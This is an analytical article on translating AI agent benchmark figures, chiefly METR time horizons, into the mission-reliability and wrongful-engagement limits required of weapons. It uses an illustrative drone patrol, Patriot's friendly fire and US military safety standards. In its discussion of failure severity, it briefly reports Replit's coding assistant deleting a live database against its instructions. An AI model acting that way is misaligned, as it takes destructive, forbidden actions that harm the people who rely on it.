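# Converting AI agent benchmark success rates into reliability requirements for weapon missions

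## Two ways of stating how often a system fails

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Researchers usually report the task difficulty at which an agent succeeds half the time, or four times in five. People who buy and certify weapons instead specify how often a system must complete its mission and, separately, how often it may do something dangerous. Anyone who wants to put an agent in charge of an armed vehicle has to convert the researchers' figures into the buyers' figures, which takes more than a change of units.

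### Agents and benchmarks

On its own, a large language model (LLM) only produces text. It becomes part of an agent when a developer wraps it in software that turns some of that text into actions. Real Python's reference entry *agent* describes a loop in which the model reads the goal, reasons about the next step, calls a tool (a search, a piece of code, a command to a machine), observes the result, and repeats. The system chooses the steps itself, whereas an ordinary script follows steps written in advance. Programmers disagreed for years about what the word "agent" covered. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) eventually accepted a short definition, "an LLM in a loop with an objective".

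The software around the model, called the scaffold, matters a good deal. According to the AI Agent Index (2025), a survey of thirty agents, testing the model alone is insufficient because the results depend on the tools and autonomy the agent has in use. A score therefore describes one combination of model, scaffold and tools. If the same model is connected to a radar feed and a weapons release, the result is a different system, and the old score does not apply to it.

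An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. The best-known one for long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. It has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and times them. It then runs the agent six times on each task, scores the runs, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. METR uses the curve to estimate the agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the agent is predicted to complete with a stated probability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), also from METR, introduced the measure.

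*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a typical result. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50 percent time horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. This means the agent should succeed about half the time on software tasks like METR's that would take a skilled person 12 hours.

The figure is an example and is no longer the record. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later METR update, came out in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and that models remain weaker where the work calls for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that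 the newest models reach tasks of about a working week, though this is third-hand.

The twelve hours describe how difficult the task is, not how long the agent can run unattended. On tasks it completes, an agent is typically several times faster than a person. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph based on only 50 percent success "does not address reliable performance". He is plainly right where weapon requirements are concerned, and an 80 percent graph would not help much with writing them either.

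### Failures per what?

A failure rate means little unless its denominator is stated. Benchmarks count failures per task, which works well for comparing agents on the same tasks but badly for many other purposes, because the rate depends on which tasks are chosen. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 percent of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. The estimated success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

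The gap between benchmark and workplace performance can be even larger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads the companies' data as showing 80 percent success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustment, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. On METR's chart, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reaches 80 percent success on four-hour tasks. Naam's adjustment is debatable, but it raises OpenAI's figure and so works against his argument.

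Counting failures per decision gives a finer measure than counting them per task, because a single task may contain dozens of decisions and the agent can get any of them wrong. The decision is the natural unit for an agent that classifies objects or approves requests, provided people can agree on what counts as one.

Failures per hour is a suitable unit for equipment that runs continuously and may break at any moment, and aviation uses it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a US Federal Aviation Administration target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. It also lists a ceiling of one in 100,000 on the probability of dangerous failure for SIL 4, the strictest grade in an industrial safety standard. This ceiling is not comparable with the aviation target, and the paper does not state whether it applies per hour, per year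 or per occasion on which the system has to act.

A commander cares about failures per mission, because the aircraft either does what it was sent to do or does not. Mission reliability is the probability that a system performs its required functions for the whole of a specified mission. A dangerous failure rate is the frequency of failures that can cause serious unintended harm. It can be stated per mission or in other units, such as per lifetime of an item, which makes sense for a munition that spends years in storage.

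Engineers often abbreviate high reliabilities by counting nines. Three nines means 99.9 percent success, or one failure in a thousand, and six nines means 99.9999 percent, or one failure in a million. The count is ambiguous without a unit. Six nines per mission is one failed mission in a million, but six nines per decision, on a mission with 200 decisions, is about one failed mission in 5,000. If a contract specifies only "six nines", the contractor and the customer could assume mission failure rates that differ by a factor of 200.

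### A six-hour patrol

In an illustrative example with invented numbers, an agent directs an uncrewed aircraft on a six-hour patrol. It makes 200 consequential decisions, such as whether a radar contact is a fishing boat, when to turn back for fuel, what to report and whether to fire. The owner requires the mission to succeed 90 percent of the time. The owner also requires that a wrongful engagement, meaning an attack on a person or object that the aircraft should not have attacked, occur in at most one mission in a million.

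Suppose that one wrong decision is enough to spoil the patrol, and that the decisions are independent, so an error at one point doesn't change the chance of an error at the next. (Independence is a strong assumption, and a later section criticizes it.) If the agent is right with probability *p* at each decision, the chance that it gets all 200 right is *p*^200.

An agent that is right 80 percent of the time makes an average of 40 wrong decisions on a 200-decision patrol. Its chance of making none is 0.8^200, or about 4 in 10^20. A fleet flying a million patrols a day since the beginning of the universe would probably not have completed one without an error. The chance of success rises slowly at first as agents improve. It is about 13 percent for an agent that is right 99 percent of the time, and about 82 percent for one that is right 99.9 percent of the time.

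If the owner needs 90% of missions to succeed and each mission takes 200 decisions, the agent's success rate per decision must be at least the 200th root of 0.9. This is about 0.99947, which allows roughly 5 errors in 10,000 decisions. When the mission's permitted failure rate is small, dividing it by the number of decisions gives nearly the same answer. Here, 0.1 divided by 200 is 5 in 10,000.

The same shortcut works for wrongful engagements. One in a million divided by 200 is 5 in a billion. Spread evenly over the flight, the two requirements look like this in each unit:

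| Unit | Failed patrols, at most | Wrongful engagements, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Per mission | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Per flight hour | about 1.7 in 100 | about 1 in 6,000,000 |
| Per decision | about 5 in 10,000 | about 5 in 1,000,000,000 |

The limit behind the five-in-a-billion figure is not extravagant, even though the figure looks absurdly strict. Per flight hour, the limit is more than 150 times looser than the aviation target that Rabanser and colleagues cite. If 100 of these aircraft each flew one patrol a day and only just met both requirements, the owner would expect about ten failed patrols every day and one wrongful engagement every 27 years. Many people would tolerate the failed patrols, but whether they would accept the wrongful engagements depends on who was attacked.

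### What the conversion needs

This aircraft therefore has at least two reliability requirements, which differ by a factor of about 100,000 per decision. An owner who also cared about losing aircraft would add another. Meeting one requirement does not guarantee meeting the other. An agent that completed 99 percent of its patrols would comfortably beat the mission target, but if each of the remaining patrols ended in a wrongful engagement, it would exceed the safety limit by a factor of 10,000. An agent that flew home at the first sign of doubt might never attack anyone wrongly, but it would be nearly useless for patrols. Designers can often make an agent safer by accepting more failed missions, and a single reliability figure does not show this tradeoff.

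Converting a benchmark score into either number requires three more pieces of information: a count of exposures, a model of how failures combine, and a breakdown of failures into harmless and harmful. METR's scores provide none of these for a patrol, and METR does not claim they do.

Exposure is the number of occasions on which a failure could occur, and counting them requires judgment. The table spreads the wrongful-engagement limit over all 200 decisions, which assumes that even a fuel calculation could lead to a wrongful attack. If only two decisions on a patrol can lead to an attack, the limit for each is 5 in 10 million, a hundred times looser than the table's. Using that limit requires showing that none of the other decisions can lead to an attack, and a radar contact misread in the second hour may well determine what the aircraft does in the fifth.

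Counting hours is no safer. A 12-hour horizon does not show that an agent can comfortably handle a six-hour patrol, because the twelve hours are a person's working time on one connected problem, and the six are time in the air. METR makes a related point that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. To the extent that a patrol is a string of short separate judgments, its length in hours cannot be placed on METR's scale. The 80 percent in the patrol calculation is also a rate per decision, whereas an 80 percent time horizon concerns whole tasks, so applying the figure from one to the other requires an assumption about what a decision is.

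The assumption about how failures combine affects the result even more. The figure of 4 in 10^20 assumes that errors are independent. If the same agent made all its errors on the one patrol in five that met fog, it would complete 80 percent of its patrols.

Benchmarks like METR's also don't separate failures by severity. They record only that a run failed, which is enough for comparing agents. Rabanser and colleagues object that accuracy alone cannot distinguish a harmless formatting error from a catastrophic action such as deleting files. They mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. A benchmark could score that the same as any other failed run. METR's tasks also give few chances to observe serious mistakes. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the ways its tasks differ from real work. Very few of the tasks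 are "punishing", and none involves coordinating or competing with other autonomous agents, but both features are common in a patrol near an adversary.

In the patrol example, an agent that only just meets the 90 percent target makes about 5 errors in 10,000 decisions, but at most 5 decisions in a billion may end in a wrongful engagement. No more than about one in 100,000 of its errors may therefore lead to a wrongful engagement. That ratio cannot be derived from a success rate, however high. It has to come from evidence about what the agent does when it goes wrong, or from a design that stops most errors from reaching the weapon.

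Folding severity into one overall safety score does not help either. Rabanser and colleagues define such a score as one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a grave one. An agent that commits a grave violation in 1 percent of its tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor one in 4 percent. Treating the two as equal may be fair for an office assistant, but an aircraft's owner who has set a limit on wrongful engagements cannot offset them with fewer paperwork errors. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because violations belong to the tail, where failures are rare and an average conceals them. They treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint instead. The owner of the patrol aircraft likewise has to state the limit on wrongful engagements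 as a separate frequency with its own unit.

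## What failure rates weapons are required to meet

Armed forces usually require rates of dangerous failure thousands or millions of times lower than any failure rate on an AI benchmark. Their requirements for mission reliability are often less strict, since they buy many weapons that they expect to fail occasionally.

### Completing the mission

A mission reliability requirement of 80 to 95 percent would not be unusual for a missile or a drone. Such a rate can be acceptable even for expensive equipment because a commander whose missile fails can often fire another, and beyond some point buying more missiles costs less than making each one more reliable. If each missile works 85 percent of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of two missiles works is 1 − 0.15², or about 98 percent.

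Spare missiles don't prevent dangerous failures, and each one adds another chance of hitting the wrong aircraft. A buyer who worries about wrongful engagements therefore has to reduce the error rate itself. This is a large part of why the two requirements differ so much.

Patriot, an American air and missile defence system, had both successes and fatal errors during the month-long invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed its performance. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and judged the missile defence effort a substantial success overall. But Patriot units also fired on two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members.

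A record of nine out of nine can't demonstrate very high reliability, because a system that worked only 72 percent of the time would still achieve it about one time in twenty. The Board did not need a figure like 99.9999 percent to call the mission a success, and most commanders wouldn't either. An agent with a true completion rate of 85 percent on its patrols might therefore come close to the mission reliability a buyer would accept.

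### The scale for dangerous failures

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), also called MIL-STD-882E, sets out the US military's general method for dealing with dangerous failures. It applies to every kind of defence system and covers mishaps, meaning events that cause unintentional death, injury, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. A missile that misses its target and lands in an empty desert has failed its mission, but this would probably not count as a mishap.

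Engineers give each hazard a severity and a probability. The worst severity, "catastrophic", covers anything that could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. Because one death is enough, an attack on a single fisherman falls in the same category as an attack on a full airliner. An owner who considers the airliner attack worse has to write that into the requirement separately.

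The combination of severity and probability gives a level of risk. For catastrophic outcomes the scale works like this:

| Probability level | Chance of the mishap | Risk if catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High |
| Remote | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
| Improbable | below 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium |

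A catastrophic mishap with a chance below one in a million is still a medium risk, which an official with the right authority must formally accept before anyone is exposed to it. People who quote "10^-6" as the military's safety requirement usually have this bottom row in mind, but meeting that figure does not remove the need for acceptance. A programme can get the risk below medium only by eliminating the hazard, and the department does not let it claim elimination based on training, warnings or protective equipment.

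Most of these numbers are also optional, because they come from an appendix that offers guidance. The mandatory part of the standard describes the levels in words, such as "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item", and gives a number only for Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. Programmes may use other numbers if they document them, but they need formal approval to change the definitions of the levels.

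Each level also covers a wide range of probabilities. A training example from NDIA, the US defence industry's association, calculates the chance of a gun firing inadvertently. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that combines the chances of component failures into the chance of an accident. The result, 1.08 in 10,000, falls in the Remote level, and so would a probability a hundred times lower.

Whether 1.08 in 10,000 is a good result depends on the denominator. The department's appendix defines frequency as the number of mishaps divided by a specified exposure, and suggests several, including the life of one item, missile firings, flight hours, miles driven and years of service. Suppose an army has 1,000 of these guns. If the figure applies to the whole life of a gun, the army has roughly a one in ten chance of ever seeing an inadvertent firing. If it applies to each hour a gun is switched on,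 and each gun is on for 500 hours a year, the army should expect 54 inadvertent firings a year, though the label would still be Remote.

These levels come from the 2012 text, but GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists a later amendment, Change 1, as the most current version. *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), a set of Pentagon slides, connects that amendment with the Defense Department's efforts to reduce civilian harm. A technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and a wider working group was considering whether to revise it, replace it with a non-government standard or cancel it. A new edition, 882F, would follow only if the department chose to revise the standard, and none seems to have appeared.

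### Figures for particular hazards

Some requirements define their units more precisely. The table gives values that engineers commonly quote, which a programme should check against the edition named in its contract.

| Event | Commonly quoted limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| A fuze arms or fires before its arming sequence begins (MIL-STD-1316) | 1 in 1,000,000 | per fuze, from manufacture until arming begins |
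| A US nuclear weapon detonates in normal storage and handling | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | per weapon lifetime |
| A US nuclear weapon detonates in an accident such as a fire or crash | 1 in 1,000,000 | per accident |
| A submunition from a US cluster weapon fails to explode | 1 in 100 | per submunition |
| A given catastrophic failure condition occurs on an airliner | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | per flight hour |

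NATO's fuze standard, STANAG 4187, takes largely the same approach as the American standard. For uncrewed military aircraft, engineers usually cite the limit in NATO's airworthiness standard, STANAG 4671, as about one catastrophic failure per million flight hours. This is much looser than the limit for airliners, which is reasonable for an aircraft with nobody on board, although a crash could still harm people on the ground.

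The two nuclear limits differ by a factor of a thousand, but the one for accidents isn't necessarily more lenient, because it applies only after a fire or crash has happened, which should be rare. If a weapon had a one in a thousand chance of being in such an accident during its life, the two limits would allow the same lifetime risk of a detonation.

The permitted failure rate for a weapon can be as high as 1 percent even when its failures are dangerous. Submunitions are the small bombs that a cluster weapon scatters, and one that fails to explode has both failed its mission and become a hazard to whoever finds it. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that, from 2019, US forces would stop using cluster weapons that left more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded. It couldn't meet that limit on schedule, and in 2017 it dropped the deadline and allowed commanders to keep using older weapons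 until replacements arrived. One percent is an ordinary failure rate for a benchmark to measure, but it isn't very safe for submunitions, since a rocket carrying 400 of them could leave four live ones on the ground and still comply.

The airliner figure is the strictest per hour. It limits each failure condition that could bring down the aircraft to one in a billion per flight hour, but people often misread it as the chance that an airliner crashes in an hour of flight. Regulators began with a record of roughly one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of these to failures of the aircraft's systems, which gives one in ten million. They then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred such failure conditions and divided by that number.

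### From tolerable events to a rate

The airliner calculation starts with how many accidents people will put up with and divides by the number of occasions on which one could happen. A weapon buyer can do the same:

required rate = tolerable number of events ÷ number of exposures

Patriot's month in Iraq shows how much the denominator of that fraction matters. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, and about 60 Patriot fire units (groups of launchers with their own radar) were in the field. The Defense Science Board concluded that the possible observations of friendly aircraft "were in the millions", so even very unlikely failures could lead to friendly fire.

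If every fire unit had one chance to observe every flight, there would have been 41,000 × 60, or about 2.5 million, such chances. This is a crude count. Many flights were out of range of many units, and a unit that did see an aircraft probably looked more than once. But it is in line with the Board's description, and it allows the same two wrongful firings to be expressed in several ways:

| Exposure | Number | Wrongful firings per exposure | Level |
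|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot engagement | 11 | about 1 in 6 | Frequent |
| Fire unit, for the campaign | 60 | 1 in 30 | Probable |
| Coalition flight | 41,000 | about 1 in 20,000 | Remote |
| Flight and fire unit pair | about 2.5 million | about 1 in 1.2 million | Improbable |

(The eleven engagements are the nine ballistic missiles and the two friendly aircraft.)

Every row describes the same events, yet the levels run from one end of the military scale to the other. A contractor would prefer the last row, while a pilot would want the third, multiplied by the number of flights. If the risk was the same on every flight, someone who flew 30 times that month had about a 1 in 700 chance of being fired on by a friendly Patriot. These estimates are rough because they are based on only two events. The long-run average for campaigns like this one could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 7 events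 per campaign.

If a commander would tolerate one wrongful firing in ten such campaigns, or 0.1 per campaign, the limit for each pair of a flight and a fire unit is 0.1 divided by 2.5 million, or about 4 in 100 million. A limit of one in a million would have allowed two or three wrongful firings per campaign, which is about what happened.

The commander could also reduce the exposures. The Board recommended safe return corridors, which are routes that keep friendly aircraft out of danger as they return. If corridors kept nine flights in ten away from Patriot units, the limit per remaining pair could be ten times looser for the same expected number of wrongful firings. This could easily cost less than making the identification software ten times better. The 0.1 has to come from a judgment about what people should accept.

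Dividing by exposures gives an average, but the errors may come in clusters. The Board found that Mode IV, the radio system friendly aircraft use to identify themselves, performed very poorly. An aircraft that can't identify itself looks suspicious to every fire unit it passes, so its encounters with them are not independent. This doesn't change the expected number of wrongful firings, but a commander might see few or none in several campaigns and then many in the next.

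A dangerous failure rate needs an operational profile as well as a unit. The profile describes the situations the system will meet and how often each occurs. The Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1. If a system misclassified only one friendly flight in 4,000 as an enemy missile, it would produce about ten false targets in a campaign with nine real ones, so more than half of its targets would be friendly. According to the Board, Patriot was designed to operate largely automatically and to suit heavy missile attacks. In an attack with hundreds of missiles and few friendly aircraft, the same error rate might have caused no friendly fire.

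### Software gets a workload instead of a number

All of this assumes that engineers can estimate the chance of a mishap, which the Department of Defense doubts they can do for software. It calls finding the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" and rules out basing it on historical data. Software is usually specific to its application, so engineers cannot estimate its reliability from the record of earlier products, as they can for a new pump that resembles older ones.

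The department's standard therefore replaces probability with control. Engineers ask how severe the worst outcome could be and how much authority the software has over it. The two answers give a criticality index, and the index sets the "level of rigour", meaning how much analysis and testing the programme has to do. For catastrophic outcomes, the result is as follows:

| Control category | What the software does | Index | Required work |
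|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware with no chance for planned, safe intervention | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it but leaves time for independent safeguards, or shows an operator information that demands immediate action | 1 | Same as above |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another controller must complete, with redundant independent safeguards | 2 | Same, without the analysis of code |
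| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding a mishap does not require the operator to act | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that affects safety | 5 | None |

In the patrol example, an agent that could fire with no chance for anyone to intervene would be in category 1. If an operator had time to stop it through an independent safeguard, it would move to category 2, but the required work would stay the same because a wrongful engagement can kill. Requiring the operator to complete each command would move it to category 3 only if the aircraft also had redundant, independent safeguards against each hazardous condition. An operator who approves whatever comes up on the screen would not be enough. The Patriot operators could intervene but had been trained to trust the software,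 and the Defense Science Board wanted them to have more control. The department advises against relying on procedures and training alone where a mishap could be catastrophic.

A contract that demands a failure rate of 10^-6 from an agent misapplies this system. In the military standard, that figure is the probability of a mishap, which usually has several causes. A wrongful engagement might need a misread radar contact, a missing identification signal and an operator who didn't look closely. The agent is responsible for part of that chain, and a later section covers how to divide the allowed probability among the parts. The standard doesn't assign a probability to software by itself.

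A team could finish all the required work and still not know whether its agent makes a dangerous mistake once in a thousand decisions or once in a million. The department says that the criticality matrix is not an assessment of risk, and that the work gives confidence that software will perform as specified.

The list is hard to finish for a language model. The department's definition of software includes data and commercial products, as well as instructions, so a purchased model with its learned parameters appears to qualify. Engineers can't read billions of parameters line by line, as they can the scaffold's code, and nobody wrote a design document explaining how the model should tell a fishing boat from a patrol boat. A cautious programme would probably have to record the analysis of design and code as incomplete. For index 1 software, it must then document the contribution to risk as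 high. The programme manager has to decide whether to seek formal acceptance of a high risk or pay for the missing work, which may be impossible to complete for a language model even with the money.

The department is too pessimistic about agents in one respect. A team can freeze a version of an agent, run it through many thousands of simulated patrols and count the dangerous errors. This gives a measured error rate, which is more than most builders of control software could have hoped for in 2012. But like a benchmark score, the rate holds only for the version and situations the team tested. The section on testing covers how many runs a given claim needs.

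### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has a separate policy for weapons with autonomous functions, Directive 3000.09. The current version appears to be *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023. One of its stated purposes is to set guidelines that minimize the probability and consequences of failures. It gives no maximum failure rate, so two programmes could both do their best to minimize failures and still end up with failure rates a thousandfold apart.

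DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes Senator Ruben Gallego, a critic of the plan, who says the directive's procedures ensure that weapons function as expected and intended, operate within geographic limits, allow for termination, and are suitably robust to adversarial manipulation. A buyer could turn most of these into maximum failure rates, such as failures per stop command or departures from the permitted area per mission. Robustness to manipulation is harder to express as a rate, because an adversary who finds a trick that works will repeat it, and the failure rate then depends on how often the adversary tries.

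The text may soon be replaced. A March primer from the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the latest update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that on 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered a new version within 90 days and annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version seems to be public.

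According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the memorandum asks for an update that will "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In his letter to the Secretary of Defense, Gallego (2026) asks how the department would reduce the risks if a revision compressed testing and evaluation. Shorter testing would still allow a fairly good check of a claim of 85 percent mission reliability, which takes only a few dozen trials. It would be much less adequate for checking a claim about wrongful engagements, because rarer failures take more trials to find.

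## What a 50 or 80 percent time horizon measures

A time horizon is one point on a curve that METR fits to an agent's results on tasks that take people anywhere from about a second to more than a day. METR runs each agent well over a thousand times, which would be plenty of trials for checking a claim of 85 percent mission reliability if they weren't spread over tasks of such different lengths.

### Tasks and human times

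Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR introduced in January 2026, contains 228 tasks. One of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, is to identify from their names which of four files is a shell script. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* also describes a nine-minute task (fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation) and an eight-hour task (speeding up a program for testing trading strategies thirtyfold). Every task comes with written instructions and an automatic scorer.

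METR times professionals who have about five years' experience on average. It sets a task's human time to the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8), while the ordinary average is five. One of the method's main authors estimates in a METR note that ordinary averages would make the human times about 25 percent longer.

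In the original study, people made 558 attempts at the longer tasks and succeeded in 286 of them. METR left out the failures when it estimated how long tasks take, because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But if someone gives up after ten hours, that is still some evidence that the task takes more than ten hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took failed attempts into account, which raised the agents' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. METR's choice therefore probably makes agents look somewhat weaker than they are.

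METR has no valid human completion time for many tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR used an expert's estimate for 29 percent of its tasks. Measured times were especially scarce for long tasks, covering only 5 of the 31 rated at eight hours or more.

The times also depend on who does the work. METR's professionals know their field but have never seen the project. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. At the same ratio, an insider would finish a 12-hour task in about 40 minutes to two and a half hours. A horizon for radar work would have the same problem, since an operator with ten years in the same strait may immediately recognise a contact that a newcomer studies for several minutes. A buyer who wants such a horizon has to specify what kind of operator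 is timed, as well as the task.

### The formula

METR first adjusts the agent's scaffold on a small separate set of tasks. It then makes its six runs per task on the main set, marks each run as a success or a failure, and fits this formula to the results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted chance that the agent completes a task, and t is the task's human time. METR estimates the other two quantities, h and β, for each agent. The horizon h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and the slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h the logarithms cancel, and σ(0) is one half. (METR gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones, so nine variations on a theme count as three tasks.)

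With natural logarithms, an equivalent formula gives the odds of success:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

An 80 percent chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80 percent horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). METR doesn't run a separate test to find it.

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of roughly 1.5 hours. The first is eight times the second, so β is two-thirds. With these values, the formula predicts 61 percent success on six-hour tasks and 89 percent on half-hour tasks. Success rises slowly as tasks get shorter because halving the length multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. The formula also predicts 20 percent success on 96-hour tasks, but METR's suite has almost no tasks long enough to check this.

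Because the curve has only two adjustable quantities, results at one end affect predictions at the other. If a new model solves more of the very long tasks, the best-fitting curve may become flatter and cross 80 percent at a shorter task length. The model would then seem less reliable on short tasks, even if it failed no more of them than earlier models did. The METR author warns about this effect and calls the 80 percent horizon "kind of an afterthought".

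The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first gave Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. The 80 percent horizon was about the same as for older models, so The Decoder concluded that Opus 4.5 mainly did better on longer tasks. That may be right, but the shape of the curve relating success rate to task length could also explain part of the gap. In METR's original study, the 50 percent horizons were four to six times as long as the 80 percent ones, while for Opus 4.5 the ratio is almost eleven.

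Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly increases between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. This is another reason figures around 27 minutes are hard to interpret. If an agent's success rate is nearly the same across that range, a small change in it can move the agent's 80 percent horizon from a few minutes to half an hour. By Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

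### Current values

The most recent 50 percent horizons on the 228-task suite include these:

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | no reliable upper limit |

The first two rows are slightly out of date because they are from January 2026, and METR corrected an error in its fitting that March. The four hours that Naam cites is the 80 percent figure for Mythos Preview.

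METR bootstraps the intervals by randomly resampling task families, tasks and runs from its data thousands of times and refitting the curve to each sample. The intervals therefore reflect how much the horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite, but not errors in the human completion times. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by only 14 percent. But a systematic error in the times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

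The upper limits are high because METR is running out of tasks that the best agents fail, and without failures it's hard to estimate where success drops. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite, which has only five tasks that long or longer. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

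Changing the task suite can also change the measured horizon, even if the agent stays the same. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 18 minutes on the older suite of 170 tasks and rose 55 percent when METR switched to the new suite. If a contract had required a three-hour horizon without naming the suite, GPT-5 would have failed the requirement in December and met it in January.

Kinniment and colleagues changed the suite again in their November 2026 update, and some of the added tasks have no automatic scorer. In one, Newsroom America reports, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Such tasks make the measurements more relevant to work that depends on judgment, but horizons from the new suite are not directly comparable with those in the table. The 12-hour figure is still good for worked examples because several outside analysts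 have examined the 228 tasks behind it.

### Human hours and flying hours

The METR author describes a time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50 percent success rate. "Serial" means that each step depends on earlier ones, as when someone debugs a complicated system and every repair reveals another fault. METR's counterexample is a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which a thousand people could finish in an hour by taking one each.

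The same test applies to the six-hour patrol in the earlier example. Suppose its owner gave each of the 200 decisions to a different operator, with a short note on what had happened so far. If the operators could decide almost as well as one person who had followed the whole flight, the patrol is mostly a collection of short tasks. Identifying a radar contact might take a skilled person one minute, and the relevant point on the horizontal axis would then be one minute, not six hours. If the operators did much worse, perhaps because a fishing boat's behaviour in the second hour explains what it does in the fifth, some of the decisions belong to a longer task. That task's length would still be the time a person needs to work it out, which excludes the waiting that makes up most of a patrol. An agent might therefore manage the patrol well with a one-hour horizon or badly with a twelve-hour one.

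An agent's speed hardly affects its time horizon. METR sets a time limit for each run but counts fast and slow successes within that limit equally. On a patrol the difference often matters, because an agent that correctly identifies an incoming missile after impact has failed, however difficult the problem was.

### Tasks of the same length

METR's curve gives one success rate for each task length, but tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always completed some, always failed others and had mixed results on the rest.

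"Always" here means in every one of a handful of runs. An agent with a 90 percent chance of completing a task would succeed six times out of six more than half the time, so a perfect record on a task in METR's suite does not show that the agent is nearly certain to complete it. The agent could fail one time in ten on some of the tasks in the best third.

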